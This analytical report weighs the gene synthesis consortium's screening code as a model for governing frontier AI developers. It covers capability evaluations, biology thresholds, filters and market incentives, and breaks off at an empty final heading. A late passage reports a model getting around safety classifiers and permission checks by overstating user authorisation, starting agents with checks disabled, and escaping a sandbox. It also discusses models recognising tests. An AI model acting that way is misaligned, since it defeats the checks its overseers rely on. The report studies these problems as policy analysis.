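# Limits of the Gene Synthesis Consortium as a Model for Governing Frontier AI Developers

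## What the IGSC does and why it is proposed as a model for AI

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) is an industry group whose members make DNA to order. Since 2009 they have agreed to check what each customer orders and who the customer is, although no law required it. Their code has drawn some attention in AI policy because the few companies that build the most capable AI models also work with a technology that outsiders could misuse, and began writing safety rules before legislators did.

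### Why a mail-order gene can be dangerous

Gene synthesis means making DNA to a customer's specified sequence. DNA is a chain of four chemical building blocks whose order carries biological instructions, and biologists measure its length in base pairs. A researcher who wanted a particular gene once had to extract it from an organism. Now the researcher can copy the sequence from a database and have a machine build it (Berman 2026, *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*). The companies that sell this service are called providers. *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes an ordinary online purchase in which the customer enters a sequence and a credit card number on the provider's website and receives the DNA by express mail. Most buyers are scientists who study cells or develop vaccines and medicines.

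DNA synthesis is risky because it can be used to build viruses. In 2002, three scientists at Stony Brook in New York reported building a working poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Virologists had known for two decades how to grow the virus from cloned genetic material, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), but the 2002 work showed that they didn't need a live virus to start from. Other groups later rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus and, in a 2018 paper, horsepox, a relative of smallpox with a genome so large that many had thought rebuilding it infeasible.

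In 2006, a reporter for *The Guardian* brought the matter to public attention by using an invented company name to order 78 of the smallpox genome's roughly 185,000 base pairs for delivery to a house in London. The fragment was harmless. Epstein and colleagues report sceptics' arguments that ordering short pieces is only the first step in a complicated process, that much of the necessary skill is hard to pass on in writing, and that there are other ways to obtain a pathogen. How much synthetic DNA raises the risk of an attack is still disputed. Providers are nonetheless well placed to intervene because they see the sequence before they make the DNA, which is why Berman calls them gatekeepers.

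### The consortium and its 80 percent

Blue Heron Biotechnology, DNA2.0, GENEART, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) on 19 November 2009, two weeks after a rival group of German firms finished its own code. The five companies had about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to the consortium's founding press release, *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. The consortium says it became a not-for-profit California corporation in 2015. It had 23 members when the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a US research network, published *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). Berman counts 36 in 2026, including makers of benchtop machines that print DNA in the user's own laboratory. Smaller companies, non-profits and academic institutions may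 join, but only companies that earn more than $5 million a year from gene synthesis may vote.

The 80 percent figure for the members' market share has hardly changed through all this growth. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (2018) repeated it when announcing a new version of its rules, and Berman repeats it for the present membership. It looks as though nobody has measured the share again, though it may have held steady while the industry expanded. Wheeler (2024), in *Developing a common global baseline for nucleic acid synthesis screening*, is more careful and says only that the IGSC has a majority of the global market.

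Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit concerned with weapons of mass destruction, infers from the market-share figure that about one order in five likely goes unscreened. This assumes that market share equals share of orders, that every member screens and that no other company does. But any company may follow the IGSC's published rules without joining, and Berman cites test orders showing that some members do not screen consistently. *India's DNA synthesis landscape* counts 111 firms offering custom synthesis in the United States, 77 in China and 31 in India. Those three countries alone have about six times as many firms as the IGSC has members, so most of these firms are outside it, though many may be small.

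### One order, step by step

IGSC members all follow the Harmonized Screening Protocol, now in version 3.0 (September 2024). Suppose a laboratory orders a gene of 1,500 base pairs.

The provider's software first compares the sequence with known ones. It searches a database that the IGSC compiles from official lists of dangerous pathogens and toxins, including the US list of "select agents" and the export control list of the Australia Group, whose member states align their controls on weapons-related goods. It also searches public archives such as GenBank, which hold sequences from all kinds of organisms. Since 2009 the rules have also required providers to compare the proteins that the DNA could encode. Many different DNA sequences encode the same protein, so a buyer could otherwise change a toxin gene until it no longer resembled the original but still produced the same toxin.

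If the software finds a match to something dangerous, a human expert reviews the order. Under the 2009 protocol, the expert accepts it, accepts it subject to further checks on the customer, or rejects it. According to Issues in Science and Technology, members had to reject any order encoding a complete infectious virus or a working toxin from the select agent list. Most matches are innocent. In July 2009, a Japanese government laboratory asked Blue Heron for 30 percent of the genome of Lujo virus, which causes a haemorrhagic fever and had been discovered only the year before. The order covered two genes for proteins in the virus's coat, presumably for a vaccine, and the company filled it after a careful review. By 2010, Blue Heron's reviewers had examined many such matches without finding a customer with malicious intent. That record could mean either that the check deters criminals or that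 very few try.

Providers also screen customers. Every buyer gives a name, an institution and contact details, which the provider checks against government lists of sanctioned persons. If an order matches a regulated pathogen, the provider must also satisfy itself that the buyer belongs to a genuine government, university, non-profit or industrial laboratory and has a legitimate use for the material. Version 3.0 includes advice on how to judge this, for instance by considering whether the customer seems knowledgeable and consistent. Members do not ship the DNA of regulated pathogens to resellers unless the resellers identify the final users and demonstrate their compliance. This combination of light checks for everyone and heavier ones for risky orders now has wide support. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds it in the IGSC protocol, in an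 international technical standard, and in British and American government documents. *Screening State of Play* describes a similar typical workflow, based on 18 interviews with providers and other stakeholders. The main difference is that some companies vet customers before accepting any order from them.

If doubts remain, the provider refuses the order and may tell the authorities, though accounts differ on whether it must do so. In the founding announcement, members "reserve the right" to refuse an order and notify the police, but Issues in Science and Technology reports that the protocol requires both if a closer look at the customer gives grounds for suspicion. Whatever the outcome, the member keeps its screening records for at least eight years, the period within which US prosecutors can bring an indictment.

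The basic screening protocol dates from 2009, and revisions have mostly broadened it. At first, the shared pathogen database was unfinished and each company used its own. By version 2, in November 2017, companies were using the shared database, which was updated annually, and the rules specified which kinds of laboratory could receive pathogen sequences. A May 2020 revision added a recommendation to screen pools of oligonucleotides, which are short single strands of DNA. Version 3.0 still requires companies to screen all sequences of 200 base pairs or more, but lowers the threshold to 50 by 2026 because a buyer can order short pieces separately and join them. Berman notes that the IGSC also acknowledges a harder problem, that some dangerous sequences are on no official list, and promises to adapt as the science develops.

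### The counterparts in AI

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. The closest equivalent to the IGSC for these companies is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined later. Its members share safety research and work on common practices for testing models.

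The actual rules are in the safety frameworks that the companies write for themselves, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In these frameworks, a company lists capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. It commits to running tests for these capabilities, called capability evaluations, and describes the safeguards it will add if a model has them. Each developer in the Forum keeps its own framework, whereas gene synthesis providers that join the IGSC all accept the same protocol.

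There are still good reasons for the comparison. Both industries have a small group of leading firms, so an agreement among a few companies covers much of the activity. In both, one company's mistake could hurt all of them. Epstein and colleagues think DNA companies probably read the *Guardian* story as a warning of the public relations problem they would all face if somebody used purchased DNA for harm. A catastrophe involving one AI model would almost certainly affect the other developers too. The dangers also overlap, since Berman lists AI chatbots and biological design tools among the reasons synthetic DNA has become riskier.

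Another argument for the IGSC model is that it uses industry expertise. Berman argues that governments often cannot keep pace with synthetic biology on their own and have to draw on what industry and scientists know. This is at least as plausible for frontier AI. A private code can also be ready before government guidance. The IGSC published its protocol eight days before the US government released even a draft of its own voluntary guidance. Issues in Science and Technology argued in 2010 that formal regulations take long to write and are hard to change, so voluntary standards backed by government policy are better suited to a fast-moving technology.

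Most of these parallels come from comparing facts about the two industries. Little published work makes the comparison itself, and Berman excludes the regulation of AI models for biology from the article, saying it involves distinct challenges and tools.

### Loke's six cases

*Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* examines whether private actors have ever governed a risky technology in circumstances like those of AI, and what made them do it. Loke wrote it as a summer research project at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with the worst outcomes of advanced technology. Loke defines self-governance as private actors coordinating on issues not obviously related to profit, with minimal involvement from governments and standards bodies.

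Loke collected 20 candidate cases from web searches, the literature and colleagues, and spent one to two hours on each. Each case was scored 5, 3 or 1 on three criteria: whether private actors led the effort, whether the risk fell on third parties, and whether a technology was involved. The first and last criteria counted double. Seven cases seemed somewhat similar to AI development, and Loke dropped one for lack of information. The remaining six include the physicists around Leo Szilard who tried in 1939 and 1940 to keep nuclear research from Germany, the 1975 Asilomar conference where biologists agreed on precautions for recombinant DNA, and the DNA synthesis companies.

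From these Loke draws five factors that seem to make self-governance more likely:

- The risk is salient, usually because of some recent event. For biology the anthrax letters of 2001 did much of this work.
- Government looks ready to step in if private actors do nothing.
- The field or industry is small. Loke has four companies controlling 80 percent of the synthetic DNA market.
- Gatekeepers lend support. Large pharmaceutical companies, which buy a lot of DNA, pressed their suppliers to screen.
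- Scientists with strong credentials back the effort.

Loke is guarded about how the third factor applies to AI. The AI community as a whole may be too large to govern itself, but few groups are trying to build artificial general intelligence, and the prospects for self-governance look better among them.

Loke calls the write-up unpolished and the scores "uncertain and highly subjective", and warns that six cases, many of them from biotechnology, may not generalise. Two other limits seem more serious here. First, Loke had planned to score each case on conflicting interests (whether the actors face different costs and want different outcomes) and on complexity (whether experts disagree about the risk and its remedy), but dropped both because an hour's research was too little to judge them. AI could differ most from DNA synthesis on these two features. Second, the five factors mainly concern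 whether self-governance starts. Loke ranks Szilard's campaign and Asilomar, not the DNA companies, as the most successful of the six cases.

The IGSC also fits Loke's definition only loosely. Its founders said they had consulted the FBI and the US Departments of Homeland Security and State for over three years before the launch. Loke concludes that "pure" self-governance is probably a mistaken idea, and that governments usually make the private rules official later.

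### What has to carry over

The IGSC can serve as a model for frontier AI only if four parts of it have working equivalents there. First, there must be a reliable check. A DNA provider can compare an order with a list of known dangers before shipping it, and an AI developer would need a test of its models that deserves similar trust. Second, the market must reward compliance, as pharmaceutical companies did when they pressed their suppliers to screen. Third, there must be some way to hold members to the code after they join, and to influence companies that never join. The IGSC is weak here because applicants must demonstrate that they can screen but, as EBRC notes, are not retested later. Fourth, there must be a route into law. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, traces how DNA screening in the United States moved from voluntary practice to executive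 and legislative action, and counts the industry's support for codified requirements among the reasons.

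## Checking a DNA sequence and checking an AI model

A DNA provider checks a customer's order, which is a fixed string of letters, and any company that runs the same software against the same database will get the same answer. An AI model's parameters are also fixed once training ends, but researchers cannot yet determine from them everything the model could help a user do. Testers therefore give the model tasks and observe a sample of its behaviour.

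| | Sequence screening | Capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One order | A general-purpose model, with many possible uses |
| Moment | Before each shipment | Mostly before release, on behalf of all later users |
| Reference standard | Databases and official lists of known pathogens and toxins | Thresholds that the developer writes and experts interpret |
| Typical errors | Missing a hazard that resembles nothing on the list; flagging a harmless gene | Missing an ability that the testers failed to draw out; crediting advice that would fail in a laboratory |

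A gene synthesis provider that misses one dangerous order can still catch the next, but if a developer underestimates a model's risks, the mistake applies to everyone who uses the model until somebody notices.

### Why the same model can get different results

A model's performance in a test depends on the prompts, tools and effort the testers use. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how a finished model gains ability when users sample its answers repeatedly, let it reason for longer or connect it to software with tools and memory. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) adds that a general model and a specialised biology program may together have abilities that testers would miss by examining each alone.

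Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the model in September, gives two small examples of how test conditions affect a model's scores. The model refused some of the dangerous biology tasks, which lowered its scores, so Anthropic took several results from an earlier version without the usual safeguards. Anthropic had also updated its software for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory virology, to support newer models' reasoning and effort settings. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 with the old software, but they scored 0.55 and 0.59 with the new software, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not regard these differences as meaningful, and both models scored far above the human experts' average of 0.221. But if a developer had set a threshold at 0.57, the software change would have reversed its conclusion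 about each model.

### Two illustrative calculations

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent of 10,000 DNA orders involve pathogen sequences. Experts must review 100 orders. The same rate among a billion requests to an AI model gives 10 million cases. If one expert can settle 50 cases a day, the DNA provider needs two days of expert work and the AI developer needs 200,000. The true rate for AI may be much lower, since most people do not ask about dangerous biology, but even one request in 10,000 would leave 100,000 cases to review. Human review makes DNA screening tolerable because experts can clear the harmless orders that the software flags. AI developers have too many cases for this, so they have to let software make nearly all of these decisions.

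The other illustration concerns rare successes. Suppose testers give a model 100 independent attempts at a dangerous task and it fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the probability of 100 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^100, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3 percent. The testers can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the true rate is no higher than about 3 percent. The usual shortcut for this upper limit is 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of attempts without a success. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a success.

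A user who made 100 independent attempts at a 3 percent success rate would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once, though he might not recognise the success. The limit holds only for the conditions the testers tried. A better prompt or a more skilled user changes *p*, and the earlier trials do not bound the new value.

### What recent biology tests found

The most direct evidence on whether AI helps beginners with dangerous laboratory work comes from a randomised trial that the Frontier Model Forum helped fund. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. They assigned 77 people to use the internet and, without the usual safety filters, the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind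 and OpenAI. The other 76 used the internet alone. Participants attempted five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

Only four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent compared with 55.3 percent), and the AI group also got further through the intermediate steps. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

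This is weaker evidence of safety than the headline result suggests. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, and so few people finished that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The models are also about a year and a half old. How much AI helps novices also depends on the kind of task. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, cite a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. According to another analysis they cite, the practical barriers in the laboratory are overstated.

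Developers cannot run an eight-week trial for every release, so they combine shorter tests with expert judgement. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known type of weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the specialists whose scarcity currently holds back the development of new weapons. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2.

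Some of the evidence for this judgement came from a 16-hour exercise in which participants used the model to produce scientific plans. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible in the time available without the model. But no plan had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new its ideas were.

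Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below the CB-2 threshold but asks what higher number would have put it above. He also doubts that this method would warn of a sudden jump when somebody finds a way around the models' remaining weaknesses. Both points seem right. A series of modest improvements can support the judgement that the latest model is not much more dangerous than its predecessor, but it does not show where the danger threshold lies.

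Anthropic also expressed uncertainty about its decisions. Its system card for Mythos 5 called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and it held the Mythos 5.1 decision "with some uncertainty". Of the experts who tested Mythos 5.1, two chemistry specialists rated its help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it zero on a scale of 0 to 4. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that the decision depends heavily on labour-intensive tests. Outsiders cannot easily repeat such tests, whereas a rival laboratory could rerun a DNA comparison in minutes.

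*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that with a single distant threshold, the evidence favours "not crossed" as long as one piece is missing. The post proposes intermediate levels, with triggers that developers would set before seeing the evaluation results. This would answer part of Mowshowitz's question, though the evaluation still wouldn't be a lookup against a list.

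Tests can also become too easy. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged the model to be roughly in line with earlier trends, relying partly on information from Anthropic.

The hardest problem may be evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quoted in another November 2026 commentary, reports more signs of it in that model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says that awareness may be more common than the company believes, and lists this as a limitation of its work on misaligned behaviour. If a model acts differently when it recognises a test, the trials no longer represent ordinary use, and the 3/*n* calculation applies only to behaviour under test. Awareness does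 not prove that a model is hiding anything, and Anthropic's monitoring found no deliberate underperformance by Mythos 5.1. DNA screening doesn't have this problem, because a sequence stays the same whether or not anyone is screening it.

### DNA screening is less tidy than it looks

Someone defending the IGSC as a model could fairly reply that this comparison makes DNA screening look easier than it is. The sequence is fixed, but experts still have to decide whether it is dangerous, and they often disagree or do not know.

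An IGSC working group built a shared test set for screening tools. *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* (Wheeler, Bartling et al., 2024) describes how the developers of four tools independently ran them on sequences from a bacterium, a group of viruses and a group of fungi. The tools had to flag each sequence, clear it, or put it in a middle category for sequences that are unique to a regulated pathogen but have no clear link to disease.

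For the viruses, the tools flagged 99.87 percent of sequences and agreed on all of them. For the bacterium *Francisella tularensis*, they agreed on 88.9 percent, but more than a third of these agreed results were in the middle category, meaning the answer was unclear. For the fungi, they agreed on about 98 percent, and nearly five-sixths of those were in the middle category. The working group had chosen organisms whose classification was relatively simple, so the tools may disagree more on harder groups.

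Many of the disputes were about rules. Of the 18 sets of disputed sequences from the bacterium, 13 were common genes that the group considered minimally risky but whose legal status was uncertain. Tool developers also weigh cost differently, with some flagging anything they cannot clear and others flagging less to save their customers money. According to a summary of Beal and Alexanian's *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2025), the IGSC's test sets show agreement on roughly 76 percent of sequences and active dispute over 5 percent. Scientists have studied the rest too little to classify them with confidence. Beal and Alexanian propose enforcing standards for the clear cases now and leaving the others for further research.

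AI has also made DNA screening less reliable. Microsoft researchers showed in 2025 that AI-designed proteins could escape screening software. Chan and colleagues explain that conventional screening relies heavily on similarity to known hazards, and a newly designed sequence may do the same harm while looking quite different. Developers later upgraded the software. The Frontier Model Forum reports that upgraded tools can detect some sequences that AI has reformulated, but that screening methods will have to keep adapting.

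DNA screening is more than a simple lookup, but it still differs from AI evaluation in a way that matters for a common code. When two screening tools disagree, their developers can examine the same sequence, settle its status and add the answer to a database for every other provider to use. After the Microsoft finding, developers could try their improved software on the sequences that had been missed. An AI evaluator can reuse old test questions, but must run new trials on each new model, and a better way of prompting can make an old result obsolete. Frontier developers can share test methods, but so far each decides for itself where the danger begins, whereas the IGSC's members can share most of their reference standard.

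### What an AI code could check

The closest AI counterpart to sequence screening is a filter on requests and answers, rather than a capability evaluation. Anthropic runs such filters, called classifiers, while people use its models. Like a DNA provider's software, a classifier examines one particular text and can stop it before delivery. The two are less alike when the classifier has to judge purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and a later update cut the model's biology interventions by about 85 percent. A DNA provider could not stay in business if it rejected nearly every order containing a gene. The Frontier Model Forum notes that when AI agents carry out long tasks, the warning signs may be scattered across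 many actions, so a filter that reads one exchange at a time can miss them.

Customer screening carries over better. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone may use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, but organisations must pass a verification programme to use Mythos. This resembles the IGSC's two levels of customer checks. However, under the terms in *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic by default keeps data on the use of Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring, while the IGSC's minimum is eight years. Ansari also sees a problem with the volume of AI requests, many of which come from other programs. A developer that checks a customer once does not know who or what is behind each request.

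Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is easier to measure than capability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. This threshold is more like the IGSC's minimum length for screening than like sequence comparison, because it selects cases to examine without showing whether they are dangerous. It can also miss capable models. In Ansari's example, an ability needs 10^26 training calculations in one design but perhaps only 10^24 in another that does more calculations when answering.

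Outsiders can also check security measures and published procedures. A developer can show an auditor how it protects a model's parameters from theft, which matters because a thief could run the model without the developer's filters. The developer can also publish which tests it will run, and an auditor can later confirm that it ran them. These checks suit an industry code because they concern what a company did, but they cannot establish that the tests found everything.

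None of this deals fully with misconduct by the model itself, which has no counterpart in a DNA order. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 caught rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it started other agents with permission checks disabled. These actions occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs, and Anthropic found that the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. If such behaviour occurred once in 10,000 independent trials, a test of 100 trials would miss it 99 percent of the time. During outside testing, the model also exploited a flaw in its restricted environment to read files beyond it, which Anthropic rated low severity. Screening customers would not have prevented these incidents, because the customer need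 not have intended any harm.

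## Market structure, competition and companies outside the code

Even a reliable check costs money, and a company that pays for it may lose customers to one that does not. Gene synthesis companies argued over this problem in 2009, when they had to decide how much checking was enough.

### The 2009 contest between codes

In mid-2008 the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB), a group of five German companies, circulated a draft code of conduct. Under the code, software would compare each order with known pathogens, and a human expert would examine any match. In mid-2009 the two largest suppliers, DNA2.0 in California and GENEART in Germany, proposed dropping the expert review. Their software would compare orders with a prepared list of dangerous sequences, so companies would not have to pay specialists to work out what a close match did. Critics objected that this would catch less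 than existing methods. By September the two firms had backed away from the proposal, according to Jonathan Tucker's 2010 article in Issues in Science and Technology.

The IASB finished its code at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that November. Lok's *Gene-makers put forward security standards* reported the next day that matches still had to go to "a molecular biologist or similar subject matter expert". The IASB's five members adopted the code, and Generay Biotech of Shanghai soon followed. GENEART and Blue Heron declined because the code left key technical decisions to an expert group that did not answer to the companies. GENEART and DNA2.0 had meanwhile been meeting other large suppliers in secret, and two weeks later this group launched the IGSC.

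Tucker found the two codes "remarkably similar" in substance. The large firms had given way on the human expert, and the IGSC kept that role. The codes differed mainly in who controlled them. Any firm could help draft the IASB code, whereas the largest suppliers wrote the IGSC protocol and only members would have a say in later changes. The IASB had also planned to certify companies every year and was considering testing them with fake orders.

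Large customers may have helped maintain the standard. The drug company AstraZeneca already required its DNA suppliers to follow the screening guidelines, and Tucker expected such buyers to gain influence as price competition reduced the number of suppliers. Stephen Maurer, a Berkeley lawyer who helped write the IASB code, said that companies that comply because they cannot otherwise compete are not doing so voluntarily.

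How much the drug companies did in 2009 is harder to establish. Maurer later credited them with favouring the stricter proposal, but he had a stake in it. Tucker names only AstraZeneca, and says automated screening was defeated because it was technically weak.

### Tucker's argument that screening pays

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, both do worse than if they had cooperated. Suppose two DNA providers earn 3 each if both screen and 2 each if neither does, because the public comes to distrust them. If only one screens, it earns 1 and its cheaper rival earns 4. Each firm earns more by not screening, so neither screens and both earn 2 instead of 3.

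Tucker argued that gene synthesis has different payoffs. Screening is cheap compared with a provider's other costs, so skipping it hardly lowers prices. Large buyers may refuse to deal with a firm that does not screen, and the black market is too small to sustain one. In the example, the lone defector's payoff would drop from 4 to below 3, so neither firm would want to be the first to stop screening.

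The argument about illicit orders is the weak step, because a provider that skips screening does not need criminals as customers. It can sell to honest scientists who want cheap DNA quickly. Tucker's own article contains a warning that fits the prisoner's dilemma better. At a workshop in January 2010, a participant feared that if the US government endorsed a weaker screening method, the companies that favoured cheap screening would adopt it and the others would follow to stay competitive.

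By not screening, a provider saves a larger share of the price on small orders than on large ones. Checking a customer costs $14.04 by hand and $1.18 with AI assistance, according to a study cited in *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. Twist Bioscience's *Gene Synthesis* page lists cloned genes from 9 cents a base, so a gene of 1,500 base pairs costs at least $135. The manual check equals about 10 percent of that price and the AI-assisted check less than 1 percent. For a 300-base fragment at 7 cents a base, or $21, the manual check equals two-thirds of the price. Repeat orders spread the cost of a check over many purchases, but these figures leave out the time experts spend on flagged sequences.

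DNA is also far cheaper than it was. IFP estimates that the materials for a poliovirus genome cost $300,000 in 2002 and would cost less than $1,000 today. Diggans and Leproust (2019) explain in *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* that screening has a fairly fixed cost, so it takes a larger share of the price as DNA gets cheaper, and companies with thin margins or few orders have a strong incentive not to screen. Both worked at Twist, an IGSC member. van der Kley (2026), in *Voluntary Weapons Control*, likewise argues that years of pressure on margins have discouraged manual review. That pressure may now be easing, because list prices seem to have stopped falling and AI is making customer checks cheaper. A 2020 prospectus that appears to be Twist's, *Synthetic biology products*, already quoted 7 and 9 cents a base.

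The preamble to NSTM-6, the US screening policy of 5 November 2026, acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete against firms that skip safeguards, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The newsletter ChinaTalk agrees that smaller suppliers can undercut the major ones, but doubts that screening is a serious burden, since the companies with most of the world's capacity chose to screen. For *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) interviewed providers and scientists, and nearly all said the biggest burden was not knowing how much screening is enough. A provider cannot tell whether it is spending more than its competitors.

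Most of these complaints come from companies that screen or from advocates of mandatory screening, and nobody seems to have measured how many orders go to a different provider for this reason. Tucker was probably right about large providers that sell to drug companies and major universities, but he was too optimistic about small ones whose customers do not ask about screening.

### A model of buyers and suppliers

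Engelhardt and Maurer, in *Industry Self-Governance and National Security*, a work in progress from 2012, analyse when buyers will demand enough safety from their suppliers. In their model, drug companies first choose a level of precaution that all DNA suppliers must meet, and the market then settles prices and quantities. Each supplier's expected liability is:

e = (1/m) × ρ(r) × L

Here *e* is the amount a supplier can expect to pay in damages, *m* is the number of suppliers, and *r* is the level of precaution. *L* is the total harm a disaster would do to society, and ρ(r) is the probability of a disaster at precaution level *r*. This probability falls as precautions increase, but each further increase reduces it by less. Engelhardt and Maurer divide by *m* because they assume terrorists pick a supplier at random.

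Suppose there are five suppliers, a disaster would cost 1,000, and ρ(r) = 1/(1 + r).

| Precaution (r) | Probability of disaster | Liability per supplier if courts recover all the harm | Liability per supplier if courts recover a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 40 | 4 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 20 | 2 |

Raising *r* from 1 to 4 saves each supplier 60 under full liability, so spending 20 on the extra screening is worthwhile. If courts make suppliers pay for only a tenth of the harm, the saving falls to 6 and the screening costs each supplier more than it saves, although it would still spare society 300 in expected harm. Such low recovery is plausible because, as Tucker points out, victims would have to trace the DNA in a weapon back to the company that made it.

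With full liability and no fear of a political backlash, the drug companies choose the level of precaution that is best for society, because the price of DNA then includes the expected harm and the companies want the lowest price. With incomplete liability, they choose too little precaution.

Engelhardt and Maurer conclude that fear of backlash does not make up for weak courts. A disaster could lead governments to regulate the whole industry out of existence, and this risk leads drug companies to demand more precaution. But the companies count only their own lost profits and ignore what patients would lose if the technology disappeared. This widens the gap between the precaution they demand and what society needs. The gap is smaller when the drug companies have more market power, because they then capture more of the technology's value and have more to lose.

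A powerful buyer, such as a large drug company, can also raise standards for everyone by refusing to deal with suppliers that do not apply its preferred standard to all their customers. Smaller buyers might prefer cheaper DNA, but they may not place enough orders to keep a less careful supplier in business. Engelhardt and Maurer show this with one graphical example and leave the general conditions for later work.

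The paper is inconsistent about whether strict standards keep new companies out. The abstract says established suppliers may deter entry by proposing a high standard, but in Proposition 5 they propose a low one, and the formal proof is still "to be added". The argument for a low standard is that strict precautions reduce each firm's expected liability, which helps smaller firms survive. Hovde and colleagues doubt that the more common concern, that expensive rules protect incumbents, applies to gene synthesis, where economies of scale are a bigger obstacle to newcomers than screening costs. The model therefore does not establish whether a strict code proposed by the leading AI developers would help or hurt their smaller rivals.

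### Who would demand safety from AI developers?

Engelhardt and Maurer assume that the risk does not grow with output, since the number of terrorists looking for DNA does not depend on how many orders drug companies place. This assumption holds only partly for AI. More customers do not mean more terrorists, but a more widely available model may give more terrorists the skills they lack. Terrorists also would not choose a supplier at random, because they can try several models and use one that answers.

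The assumption fails for accidents and misconduct by the model itself, because every use is another chance for something to go wrong. If each use carried an independent one-in-a-billion chance of a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident would be about 1 percent over ten million uses and about 63 percent over a billion. A developer whose usage is growing would have to keep making each use safer to hold the total risk steady.

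Developers may also be unable to pay for the harm they cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) considers a $20 billion judgment, about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could pay it, but many AI startups could not have on their mid-2025 finances. Those finances have changed quickly. Trout put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion. In a November 2026 securities filing, the company reported $17 billion for the third quarter alone.

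Several groups could try to take on the role of the drug companies. Insurers could refuse to cover a developer, or require precautions first. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, sees considerable potential in this, but finds that existing policies leave most catastrophic AI losses uninsured. He does not expect insurers to insure these losses unless governments require developers to buy coverage.

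Business customers have a motive similar to AstraZeneca's, since a company that relies on AI would suffer if a disaster led governments to shut the models down. But these customers are spread across the economy, and few are large enough to dictate terms. They would also have to insist on safeguards that apply to the developer's other customers, though their most immediate worries are leaks of their own data and errors in their own work.

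Cloud providers have more concentrated power because they rent computing capacity to developers and sell access to models. However, Amazon, Google and Microsoft also build their own models and have invested in other developers, so they would be policing their competitors or their own investments.

Governments look like the customers best placed to get AI developers to follow a code. IFP spoke to a German DNA provider that adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US federal research grants. Hopkins recommends using federal purchasing to encourage screening and expects American market rules to spread the practice abroad. A government could buy AI only from developers that follow a code. It would probably have less influence than in DNA synthesis, because public money pays for much of the research that uses synthetic DNA but for a smaller share of AI use.

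### The price of holding back a model

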